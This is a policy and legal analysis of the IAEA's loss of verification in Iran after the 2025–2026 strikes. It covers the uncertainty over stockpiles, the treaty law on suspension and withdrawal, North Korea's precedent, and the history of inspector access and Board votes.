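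The dates below, from the IAEA's September 2025 report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, show how far the two kinds of knowledge had diverged when the strikes began on 13 June 2025.

| Subject | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Pilot enrichment plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| Fordow enrichment plant | 10 June 2025 |
| Main enrichment plant, Natanz | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks and fuel | 17 May 2025 |
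| Centrifuge and component manufacture | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |
| Ore concentrate | February 2021 |

In its 2025 reply to the IAEA, Iran maintained that its 60 per cent enrichment and stockpile were fully under the agency's monitoring and verification. This was close to true for the declared stockpile, since inspectors had verified nearly all of it, but the statement did not cover the centrifuges.

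### Why unknown machines make stocks uncertain

In the simple model, inspectors know P. If they can count the centrifuges in a plant but not those the workshops produce, P becomes uncertain and can grow.

Suppose a country has 100 known machines that each make 1 kg a year. Over four years they can make 400 kg. If unmonitored workshops could add 50 machines a year, and each started work as soon as it was finished, total output over t years could reach 100t + 25t<sup>2</sup> kg. After four years that is 800 kg, twice what the known machines could make alone.

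Iran's case is even harder because the IAEA lost sight of the workshops more than four years before it lost sight of the uranium. In the example, a four-year gap would allow for 200 unseen machines in storage when inspectors left the plants. The country could then make up to 325 kg in the following year, instead of 100 kg. If those machines had been running at a hidden plant all along, they could already have made up to 400 kg that was missing from the "verified" stock.

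These are upper bounds and do not show that Iran built such a plant. A hidden plant would need a building, power, trained staff and uranium missing from the accounts, but it could be small. Albright and colleagues estimated that four cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) could turn part of Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in a week or less. Iran's IR-6 cascades at Fordow had 166 centrifuges each. Four cascades of that size would have about 660, less than 6 per cent of the nearly 11,700 advanced centrifuges that Iran had installed at its declared sites.

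Losing early design information makes this problem worse, because inspectors may not know where to look for new machines. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when the attacks began, and a year later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was.

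## Suspension, non-compliance and withdrawal in law

A state that stops reporting to the IAEA or shuts out the agency's inspectors may be suspending its safeguards agreement, breaching it or withdrawing from it, and each has different legal consequences.

*Suspension* here means that a state stops some or all reporting or access but remains a party to the agreement. Lawyers also use the word more narrowly, for a period when a treaty's duties lawfully do not apply. A state that suspends cooperation without the right to do so is also in breach. *Non-compliance* is a breach of the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors decides whether one has happened. *Withdrawal* means leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty through its exit clause.

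| Act | Who decides | Formal step | Safeguards duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The state | None in the safeguards agreement | Continue, unless general treaty law releases the state |
| Non-compliance | The IAEA Board | A finding, which the Board must report to the Security Council | Continue, with a demand to correct the breach |
| Withdrawal | The state | Three months' notice to all parties and the Security Council | End with treaty membership, except under some older agreements |

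Inspectors may lose access in all three cases, but the state's duty to account for its material differs. If a state unlawfully suspends cooperation, the IAEA can demand reports for the whole time the state provided none, whereas a state that validly withdraws doesn't have to account for anything it does afterwards.

### The rules for an emergency

Iran's safeguards agreement, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, very closely and numbers most of its articles the same way. (INFCIRC means "information circular", an IAEA document series.) Iran's agreement contains several rules for abnormal situations.

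In addition to ordinary reports, Article 68 requires a state to send a *special report* "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that more than an agreed amount of nuclear material has been or may have been lost, or if the containment has unexpectedly changed so that somebody could remove material without authority. In November 2025, the IAEA told Iran that Iran owed such a report on the bombed plants. In *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Kaifu (2025) urged Iran on Japan's behalf to submit it.

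Under Articles 73 and 77, the IAEA can seek special inspections if it considers the state's information inadequate. If the state refuses the wider access, the dispute can go to arbitration. The Board can still call on the state to act at once under Article 18, without waiting for the result, if it decides that action is "essential and urgent" for verification.

Article 76(d), by contrast, covers a state that wants to restrict access. If the state concludes that unusual circumstances require "extended limitations on access", it and the IAEA must promptly arrange for the agency to do its work within those limits. The state can start this process alone but cannot settle the outcome without the IAEA.

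Under Article 19, the Board may report a matter to the UN Security Council without evidence of diversion, if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. This low threshold matters when a state refuses access, because the refusal can prevent the IAEA from finding evidence of diversion. Before reporting, the Board must take account of the assurance that safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. The Board made an Article 19 finding about Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, so it cannot have rested on the shutdown that followed.

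If the Board finds a state non-compliant, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute says it must call on the state to correct the breach immediately and report the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not fully correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The IAEA can also suspend the state's membership rights. None of these measures gives inspectors access to buildings. The Statute also sets no deadline for the report. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 but did not decide to report it to the Security Council until February 2006.

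The safeguards agreement has no exit clause, and under Article 26 it lasts as long as the state is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X of the treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must notify every other party and the Security Council three months in advance and describe the events. Because the state judges its own interests, other parties cannot veto its exit, but they can dispute whether its notice meets the conditions.

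### Iran's case for stopping

Iran has set out its legal position in letters and notes that the IAEA circulates to its members. The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, published a November 2026 note in which Iran reaffirms the arguments in five earlier circulars. Iran's case has three main premises.

Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), circulated before a Board vote, counts at least 17 waves of attacks on the country's nuclear facilities between 13 June 2025 and 4 April 2026. Iran also points out that the IAEA itself stopped the inspections and withdrew its inspectors. The IAEA confirms this and gives safety as the reason. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

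The next premise is that the agreement has no provisions for war. In a March 2026 note published by the Iranian news agency ILNA, Iran calls Article 68's reference to an unusual incident wholly inadequate for attacks on this scale. Citing the records of Committee 22, the IAEA committee that drafted the model agreement, Iran says the committee recognised that a war or civil war might leave an agreement in force formally but not in practice. Iran adds that there is no established procedure for inspecting bombed facilities, so the two sides would first have to agree on one.

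Iran's final premise is that it has no firm guarantee that information the IAEA collects would not help to plan further attacks. The United States sits on the agency's Board and, Iran argues, will inevitably learn what the agency learns. Iran also cites an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and the people who work on it.

Iran concludes from these premises that it may temporarily postpone normal safeguards in good faith while its obligations remain in force. It separately claims a right under international law to suspend those obligations, but says it has never done so. Its ambassador repeated this to the Board in November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, and added that Iran would judge each inspection request individually. Iran's claim that it has not suspended anything is hard to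 reconcile with the law its president signed in July 2025, which Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) describes as the basis for suspending cooperation. Iran replies that it has never invoked this law as a reason for not meeting its obligations.

The first premise is strongest for the bombed plants, where access may be dangerous and the procedures are unsettled, and much weaker elsewhere. In June 2026 the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the strikes of June 2025 had not affected. Three are at the Bushehr nuclear power station, which inspectors had just visited. The agency had received no information about the other ten during the reporting period and had no access to them. The threat of another attack could still make a visit to an undamaged laboratory risky, but it is less clear why it would prevent Iran from sending accounts.

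Uncertainty about the damage also does not excuse the missing special report. Iran wrote in March that it could not yet determine the amount and condition of the material that might have been lost. But Article 68 applies as soon as a state believes there *may* have been a loss, so Iran could have started by reporting what it knew and did not know.

On the second premise, Article 76(d) is close to a wartime provision, although it does not mention war. The IAEA and Iran agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran later declared that agreement terminated. The Committee 22 record, as Iran quotes it, also supports the IAEA's view that the safeguards agreement stays formally in force.

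Iran's concern about information has some basis in the text, since Article 5 lets the IAEA give specific safeguards information to the Board. Article 8(c) partly addresses this by requiring the agency to be prepared, at Iran's request, to examine especially sensitive design information on Iranian premises without taking it away. But this does not cover reports on nuclear material. Inspectors most need to know where the enriched uranium is, which is probably also what an attacker would most like to know. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, promised confidentiality again on 12 November, but the agency cannot guarantee what a government will do with information it obtains.

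### The IAEA's reply, tested against treaty law

Grossi replied, in letters published by the Lebanese broadcaster Al-Manar, that the agreement remains in force and that neither party can suspend it. He also argued that the two sides could deal with the causes of the crisis and restore safeguards at the same time. The IAEA's June report had put the legal point more strongly, stating that Iran could not suspend implementation "under any circumstances".

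The usual standard for such claims is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It does not apply directly, because Iran has never ratified it and it covers only treaties between states, whereas the safeguards agreement is between a state and an organisation. A parallel 1986 convention covers agreements of that kind but has not entered into force. Even so, the International Court of Justice treats the main rules on ending and suspending treaties as largely binding on everyone under customary law. Iran relied on the 1986 convention in an earlier *Explanatory Note* to the IAEA.

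Article 57 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows suspension if the treaty provides for it or all parties consent. Iran's safeguards agreement does not let it suspend safeguards by choice, and the IAEA does not consent, so Iran would need one of the convention's other grounds.

Under Article 60, one party's material breach can entitle the other to suspend the agreement. The other party to Iran's safeguards agreement is the IAEA, which did not attack Iran. The United States and Israel did, but they are not parties to the agreement. Iran accuses the IAEA of failing to condemn the strikes, but the agreement does not require it to do so. Article 60 might let the IAEA suspend the agreement in response to a breach by Iran, but this would release Iran from the duties that the agency wants it to perform.

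Article 61, on impossibility, lets a party suspend a treaty if something indispensable for carrying it out has temporarily disappeared. This might cover measures at a destroyed plant, such as reading a camera that no longer exists. It does not obviously cover the undamaged sites or the uranium, which Iran must account for wherever it is.

Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining duties. Iran could argue that it accepted inspections on the assumption that nobody would bomb the sites it declared. But if Committee 22 discussed war, as Iran maintains, the drafters foresaw at least part of the problem.

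None of this quite proves the IAEA's "under any circumstances", because Article 73 leaves open what happens to treaties when hostilities break out. The UN's International Law Commission tried to fill this gap in 2011 with its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties*. Under these articles, armed conflict does not automatically suspend a treaty, but a state defending itself may suspend one to the extent that it conflicts with self-defence. The state must give notice, and the other parties may object. The articles are not binding and do not directly cover an agreement between a state and an organisation, but they are probably the best support for Iran's claim that a right to suspend exists. Since Iran insists that it has not used that right, the IAEA can maintain that Iran's duties continue without proving that no state could ever suspend them.

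Iran's claim that it cannot perform its duties falls under a different area of law, the rules on state responsibility. These rules excuse a state if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance "materially impossible". That test is stricter than "materially impracticable", the phrase Iran used in February, although by November its letters were calling implementation practically impossible. The excuse lasts only as long as its cause. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice held that a state of necessity does not end a treaty, and that the duty to comply revives once the necessity is over.

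Iran's later wording fits this rule well. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran promised that month to resume full implementation "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". Grossi welcomed Iran's statements as important and encouraging. The difficulty is who decides when conditions permit. In its June paper, Iran asks for a full and permanent end to all attacks and threats. Since nobody can prove that a threat has ended permanently, an excuse that is temporary in law could last indefinitely. On 11 November Iran also ruled out talks on technical arrangements for the time being, but denied that this was a refusal to cooperate.

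Either side could take much of this dispute to arbitration under Article 22, and the tribunal's decision would bind both. But the article excludes disputes about an Article 19 finding, so a tribunal could not overturn the Board's finding of June 2025.

### North Korea's two notices

Iran's foreign ministry said in November that Iran would keep its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as it remained a party, which leaves open the possibility of withdrawal. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving the treaty, and the other parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal took effect.

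In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused. On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal under Article X, citing a military exercise by the United States and South Korea and what it considered the agency's bias. The treaty's depositary governments, Russia, Britain and the United States, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. On 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal after talks with the United States. Article X has no procedure for suspending a notice. For the rest of the decade North Korea claimed a special status and accepted only some of the inspections that its safeguards agreement required.

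On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, reasoning that all but one day of the notice period had passed in 1993. There are at least three ways to read this. If a state can suspend its notice and later resume it, North Korea left on 11 January 2003. If the 1993 notice had lapsed, the announcement was at best a new notice, and North Korea left on 10 April. If the announcement also failed to meet the conditions of Article X, for example by not properly notifying every party, North Korea never left.

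The parties have avoided choosing between these readings. At a treaty meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates did not have to decide whether the country still had a seat. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that it retract its withdrawal, and ordered it to act in accordance with the treaty and its safeguards agreement. The order created a duty under the UN Charter whether or not North Korea was still a party to the treaty, but North Korea did not comply.

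The two notices show that the three-month notice period provides little protection. A state can use up most of it, return to partial cooperation for years and then claim that it needs only one more day of notice. No extra inspections are guaranteed during that period, and the Security Council does not have to decide anything before it ends.

### Safeguards that can outlast treaty membership

The older agreements, which cover only particular facilities or material, follow the rules in INFCIRC/66. The state promises not to use the covered items for any military purpose. India, Israel and Pakistan still have such agreements. For 2022, the IAEA (2023) concluded that the items under these safeguards had remained in peaceful activities, but it drew no conclusion about anything else those countries possess.

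An agreement of this type does not depend on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so leaving the treaty does not end it. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the rules, under which safeguards follow the material and cover any new nuclear material that the state produces with it. Safeguards end, for example, when the state returns the material to the supplier, when the IAEA determines that it has been used up or diluted beyond use, or when the state places equivalent material under safeguards instead. They can also end when the agreement expires, so the IAEA's Board adopted a policy in 1974 that new agreements should last as long as the items they cover need safeguards.

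Many treaty members signed such agreements before they accepted comprehensive safeguards. Article 23 of Iran's comprehensive agreement suspends its older ones while it is in force, but Iran's promise not to use the items they cover for military purposes continues. If Iran left the treaty, any older agreement that had not expired could apply again.

This backup can cover an imported reactor and the plutonium made in it, but may not cover a centrifuge plant that the state built itself and runs on its own uranium. It also depends on the state's cooperation, as any inspection does. North Korea signed an agreement of this type in 1977 for a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but the agreement has not kept inspectors there.

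### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, has proposed that the Security Council decide how it will respond before the next crisis. In *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime* (2009) and related papers, he recommends a binding resolution that names no country and applies whenever the IAEA finds a state in non-compliance. The Council would then temporarily give the agency powers beyond the Additional Protocol, including wider access to sites, documents and people. If the state still did not cooperate, it would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and other governments would have to stop military cooperation with it.

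Goldschmidt would add a similar rule for withdrawal. If a state left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance, the Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace. The nuclear material and equipment the state had acquired as a member would remain under safeguards. He also wants states with enrichment or reprocessing plants to accept INFCIRC/66-type agreements in advance, so that this older form of backup would also cover plants a state had built itself.

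The argument for acting early is that governments may find it easier to agree on a general rule than to punish a particular ally. Under such a rule, a state would also gain less by arguing about suspension or notice periods, because its duties would come from the UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties.

Some governments object that this would rewrite Article X without the consent of the parties, since a state would lose much of the freedom that withdrawal is supposed to give it. Many non-aligned countries also dislike the Security Council making general laws, particularly since its five permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states and can veto any action against themselves. Another problem is that if the trigger depends on a vote by the IAEA Board, alliances will influence how members vote, and a state that expects to lose may withdraw first.

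The veto may be the largest obstacle, because all five permanent members would have to accept a rule that might later bind states friendly to them. In November 2026 China and Russia issued a joint statement with Iran that made the full return of inspectors conditional on an end to attacks and threats (Al-Manar, *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*). Neither China nor Russia seems likely to support automatic penalties for a state in Iran's position.

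The Council has accepted a much weaker version of Goldschmidt's proposal, with no automatic penalty. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, it undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to require that safeguards continue on the goods they supply, and to reserve the right to take them back. Even Goldschmidt's version would depend on the state obeying the Council, and Iran already rejects the Council's earlier resolutions on its nuclear programme, saying they have been terminated.

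## Iran since June 2025: a suspension in practice

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and the Board judged that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully in explaining them. The Board has to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, but it delayed the report to give Iran time.

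Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The strikes lasted until 24 June, and the United States hit three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA, with Iran's agreement, stopped its inspections for safety reasons as soon as the attacks began, and it had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran itself suspended cooperation later, on 2 July, when President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law halting it until the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, determines that certain conditions hold.

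On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Iran promised to explain the measures in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The IAEA has since received no report on the material at the bombed plants, so it does not know whether Iran moved any uranium before the bombs fell.

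The strikes damaged an unfinished reactor and seven facilities that contained nuclear material, including the three enrichment plants then operating. Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges in those three plants. The IAEA judged from satellite images that Fordow had probably suffered very significant damage, and it saw signs of direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz. It cannot tell how many centrifuges still work.

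### The stock on 13 June 2025

The IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025 combines Iran's declarations, the agency's own checks up to 12 June and the plants' past operating records. Each figure in the last column of the table is the mass of material in a class multiplied by the highest enrichment in that class and divided by the significant quantity, so the figures are upper limits. The 20 per cent material is treated as highly enriched.

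| Enriched uranium | Mass (kg) | Change since the previous report (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, up to 60% | 440.9 | +32.3 | 10.6 |
| Gas, up to 20% | 184.1 | −90.4 | 1.5 |
| Gas, up to 5% | 6,024.4 | +515.6 | 4.0 |
| Gas, up to 2% | 2,391.1 | +169.7 | 0.6 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 | None | Depends on enrichment |
| Total | 9,874.9 | +627.3 | |

The uranium enriched up to 60 per cent made up less than 5 per cent of the total mass but nearly two-thirds of the significant quantities in the gas.

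Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this 60 per cent uranium. The other 8 kg, roughly a week's output at the rate of the preceding four weeks, contained at most 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 kg of uranium-235, or about 0.2 of a significant quantity. Even if Iran had secretly taken all of it, it would have had much less than it needed for one bomb. Inspectors can now verify none of the 440.9 kg stock, so the unverified amount is 55 times larger than on the day the strikes began. The whole stock contained up to 440.9 × 0.6 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities.

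The true figure could be higher or lower than 440.9 kg. Araghchi said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching uranium because the attacks had hit its plants. If that is true and still holds, 440.9 kg remains an upper bound, but the IAEA cannot confirm it. The strikes may also have destroyed or buried some of the stock. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed that most of it was intact, according to a Reuters story carried in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). The IAEA has also said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If all of that is enriched to 60 per cent, it would be about 4.8 significant quantities. The agency has not publicly suggested a location for the rest, which could be up to 240 kg.

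### How access came back and was lost again

Inspectors returned to Iran in late August 2025, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume safeguards everywhere else. Iran would report on the bombed facilities and their material "at the earliest possible time", and the IAEA would continue to give advance notice of visits to undamaged ones. Technical staff would review the safeguards approach for each facility. Iran would follow its new internal procedures, which Grossi expected to open the way to inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

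Within two days, the IAEA notified Iran of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven more inspections at Isfahan. Iran at first admitted inspectors only to the Tehran Research Reactor. After the agency complained in October, Iran opened the other three facilities in Tehran. On 11 November, Iran pointed out that the IAEA had carried out 11 inspections since the end of August. It also told the agency that any cooperation depended on the Supreme National Security Council.

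On 20 November the Board passed a resolution telling Iran to report on its uranium without delay, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. The termination had limited practical effect. Iran continued to admit inspectors to undamaged sites, and the IAEA reported that by late February 2026 they had visited all of them except an unfinished power station that contained no nuclear material. The most important part of the Cairo agreement was the report on the bombed plants, which Iran had not delivered even before the termination.

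The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time. In March, IAEA analysts saw on satellite images that the attacks had damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab.

| Period | Where inspectors went |
|---|---|
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | Nowhere |
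| 27 August 2025 to 27 February 2026 | 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities, and one smaller location |
| 28 February to 31 May 2026 | Nowhere |
| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| From then until early September 2026 | Nowhere |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr |

Inspectors lost access to the undamaged sites during both interruptions, but after the second Iran reopened only Bushehr. The IAEA had confirmed that, as of late December 2025, nobody was reprocessing used fuel at two facilities in Tehran with the shielded cells for such work, but in June 2026 it could no longer tell whether anyone was.

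News accounts differ on whether inspectors visited Bushehr once or twice in the autumn. The Business Times counted two visits in the three months before the November report, while JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) mentioned only one, from 12 to 15 September. Either way, the visits did little to settle the main question, because Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5 per cent, and measuring it provides no information about the 60 per cent stock.

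### The tunnels at Isfahan and a plant without an address

Early in 2026, IAEA analysts saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The agency wrote to Iran about the traffic on 6 February and asked to verify the inventory inside. In its report of 27 February, it confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and up to 60 per cent in the complex. Iran could have been removing uranium, repairing the tunnel, bringing in equipment or blocking the entrance against another attack, and the agency drew no conclusion about which. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow and said that it could not establish the purpose without going there.

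Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant the day before the first strikes. In its letter, Iran placed the plant at the site of a nuclear fuel company and offered the design information for examination there. The IAEA has counted the plant among Iran's 22 declared facilities ever since, but inspectors have never visited it, and the agency still does not know its exact location, whether it is operating or whether it contains nuclear material.

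Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places the planned plant inside the mountain. If this is right, Iran intended to enrich uranium close to where it kept its most highly enriched stock. The plant may still have been an empty hall, since Iran wrote only that it "intends to establish" a plant.

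In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that both the plant and the tunnels had been attacked. The agency then offered to examine the design documents at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so that work could begin without anyone entering a damaged tunnel. Iran had not accepted by November. Danger at the site cannot explain this, but Iran may fear revealing the site's location.

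### What "not able to conclude" means

In its November 2026 report the IAEA said that it was "not able to conclude" that there had been no diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful activities in Iran. The agency lacked the evidence for its usual conclusion. It did not report that Iran had diverted anything, and it has published no evidence that Iran did.

Iran could have moved its uranium to a safer place without diverting it, provided the material was still meant for peaceful use, but failing to report the move would be a separate breach. At a press conference on 7 September, Grossi said he wanted Iran to tell him whether the attacks had changed the stock, and whether particular places were inaccessible and why. He said Iran had not been willing to discuss this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic-language news report *غروسي يحذر من «قلق خطير» بشأن منشآت إيران* (2026).

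The Board had used almost the same words on 12 June 2025, when it found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. At that time inspectors had checked about 98 per cent of the declared 60 per cent uranium, and the doubt came from possible undeclared material at the old sites. By November 2026, despite the similar wording, the IAEA knew much less, and the doubt also covered the declared stock.

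In October 2026 Grossi said that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). This is moderately reassuring about large plants at known locations, but much less so about the uranium, which Iran could move or store without repairing anything.

### Who caused the shutdown

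Western governments hold Iran responsible. In June 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that Iran faced extenuating circumstances, but said that its cooperation fell far short of its duties (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, June 2026). In September they argued that there was no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). At the Board's meeting on 19 November they accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

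Iran says the attacks caused the shutdown. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, made this argument to the Board in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025). In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, went further and blamed the attacks for the alleged non-compliance itself, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). His explanation fits later events better, but it cannot be right about the original finding, which came before the first strike and concerned Iran's conduct since 2019.

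The record of access partly supports Iran's account. Access collapsed twice, each time on the day an attack began, and the IAEA itself stopped the work. Between the two wars, Iran slowly let inspectors back into nearly every undamaged facility, which would be odd if it had simply wanted an excuse to end all inspections.

Inspections at Bushehr fit poorly with Iran's position, however. Iran told the IAEA four times in March and April 2026 that the Bushehr site had been attacked, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors were working there again by 1 June. The reactor was not damaged, so the case differs from Fordow or Natanz, but it shows that inspections can resume soon after an attack if Iran wants them to. The undamaged laboratories in Tehran, which inspectors had visited the previous autumn, stayed closed to inspectors.

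Iran has also given different conditions for reopening the bombed sites to inspectors. In February 2026 it wanted an end to the threats. In August the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, asked for an approved protocol for inspecting sites under wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Grossi said in September that Iran was now waiting for a wider political agreement. In mid-November a deputy foreign minister demanded that the war end permanently and that Iran's other conditions be met. On 29 November Eslami said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

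These conditions are compatible with one another, but only some of them concern the safety of inspectors. The IAEA could help write a protocol, and had already agreed procedures in Cairo, but it cannot end a war. Grossi told the Board on 13 June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and recalled resolutions by the agency's members that call such attacks a violation of international law, but Iran wants an explicit condemnation of the Israeli and American strikes. On the danger to inspectors, Grossi points out that IAEA teams work near the front line in Ukraine under arrangements negotiated for each mission.

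### Could inspection data guide an attack?

Iran's more serious argument is that inspections would identify targets for attack. Israel attacked the day after the IAEA Board's June 2025 finding, and the second war began the day after the agency reported the traffic at Isfahan, as noted in Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

The timing does not prove that the IAEA's information led to the attacks. By late February President Donald Trump had already massed forces in the region and was threatening to use them. The images of Isfahan came from commercial satellites, so any government could have bought them. The same report also confirmed which kinds of uranium Iran had kept in the tunnels, which satellite images could not show. But diplomats had been saying this for months, so the report probably confirmed a known target rather than revealing a new one.

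The Board's reporting rules give Iran a stronger case. In November 2025 the Board told Grossi to include the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium in his regular reports. The reports go to all 35 governments on the Board, including the United States, and at the same time to the Security Council. News agencies usually see them on the day the IAEA circulates them. If Iran declared where its uranium was, Grossi would have to pass the location to a government at war with Iran under his current instructions.

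The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, including the whereabouts of scientists, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran called the offer appalling, warned that it could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and asked the IAEA and the UN to condemn it. Grossi's promise of confidentiality addresses the worry that an individual inspector might sell secrets, as far as any employer can, but it does not change what the agency must report to the Board.

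Some of Iran's critics argue the opposite. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) calls transparency the surest protection against attack. The events of June 2025 are poor evidence for this, because Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that inspectors had visited within the previous three weeks. Secrecy has not protected Iran reliably either. In September 2026 Trump threatened to strike Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz, and said that the United States knew about everybody who was moving there. The United States can evidently watch the outside of such sites without inspectors. Inspectors could report what is inside, but it is hard to say whether this would make an attack more or less likely, because a full count of the uranium might calm fears of a secret bomb but would also show an attacker where to aim.

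### What the Board's votes changed

Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس* (2025), a Persian-language news report, records that the Board's resolution of 20 November 2025 passed with 19 votes in favour, three against and 12 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger opposed it. The Board demanded a report from Iran and asked the IAEA to report every quarter on whether Iran was complying with six older Security Council resolutions, which order it to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water work. Those resolutions had come back into force that September, although Iran regards them as void. In practice, the Board's request gave inspectors more to verify when they could verify very little, and each report since has listed suspensions that the agency cannot confirm.

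On 10 June 2026 the Board passed another resolution, telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it. In the middle of the month the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and for a few days diplomacy looked more promising. Tehran then ruled out access to the bombed sites, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). A day later Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspectors did not enter any Iranian facility between the Bushehr visit in early June and the September Board meeting.

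The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, nearly 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. The sponsors pointed out in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (September 2026) that the Board had put off the report at four further meetings. This time 23 members voted in favour, four more than last time, and eight abstained, four fewer. The same three countries voted against. Russia and China joined Iran in denying that the IAEA had any legal basis for the report.

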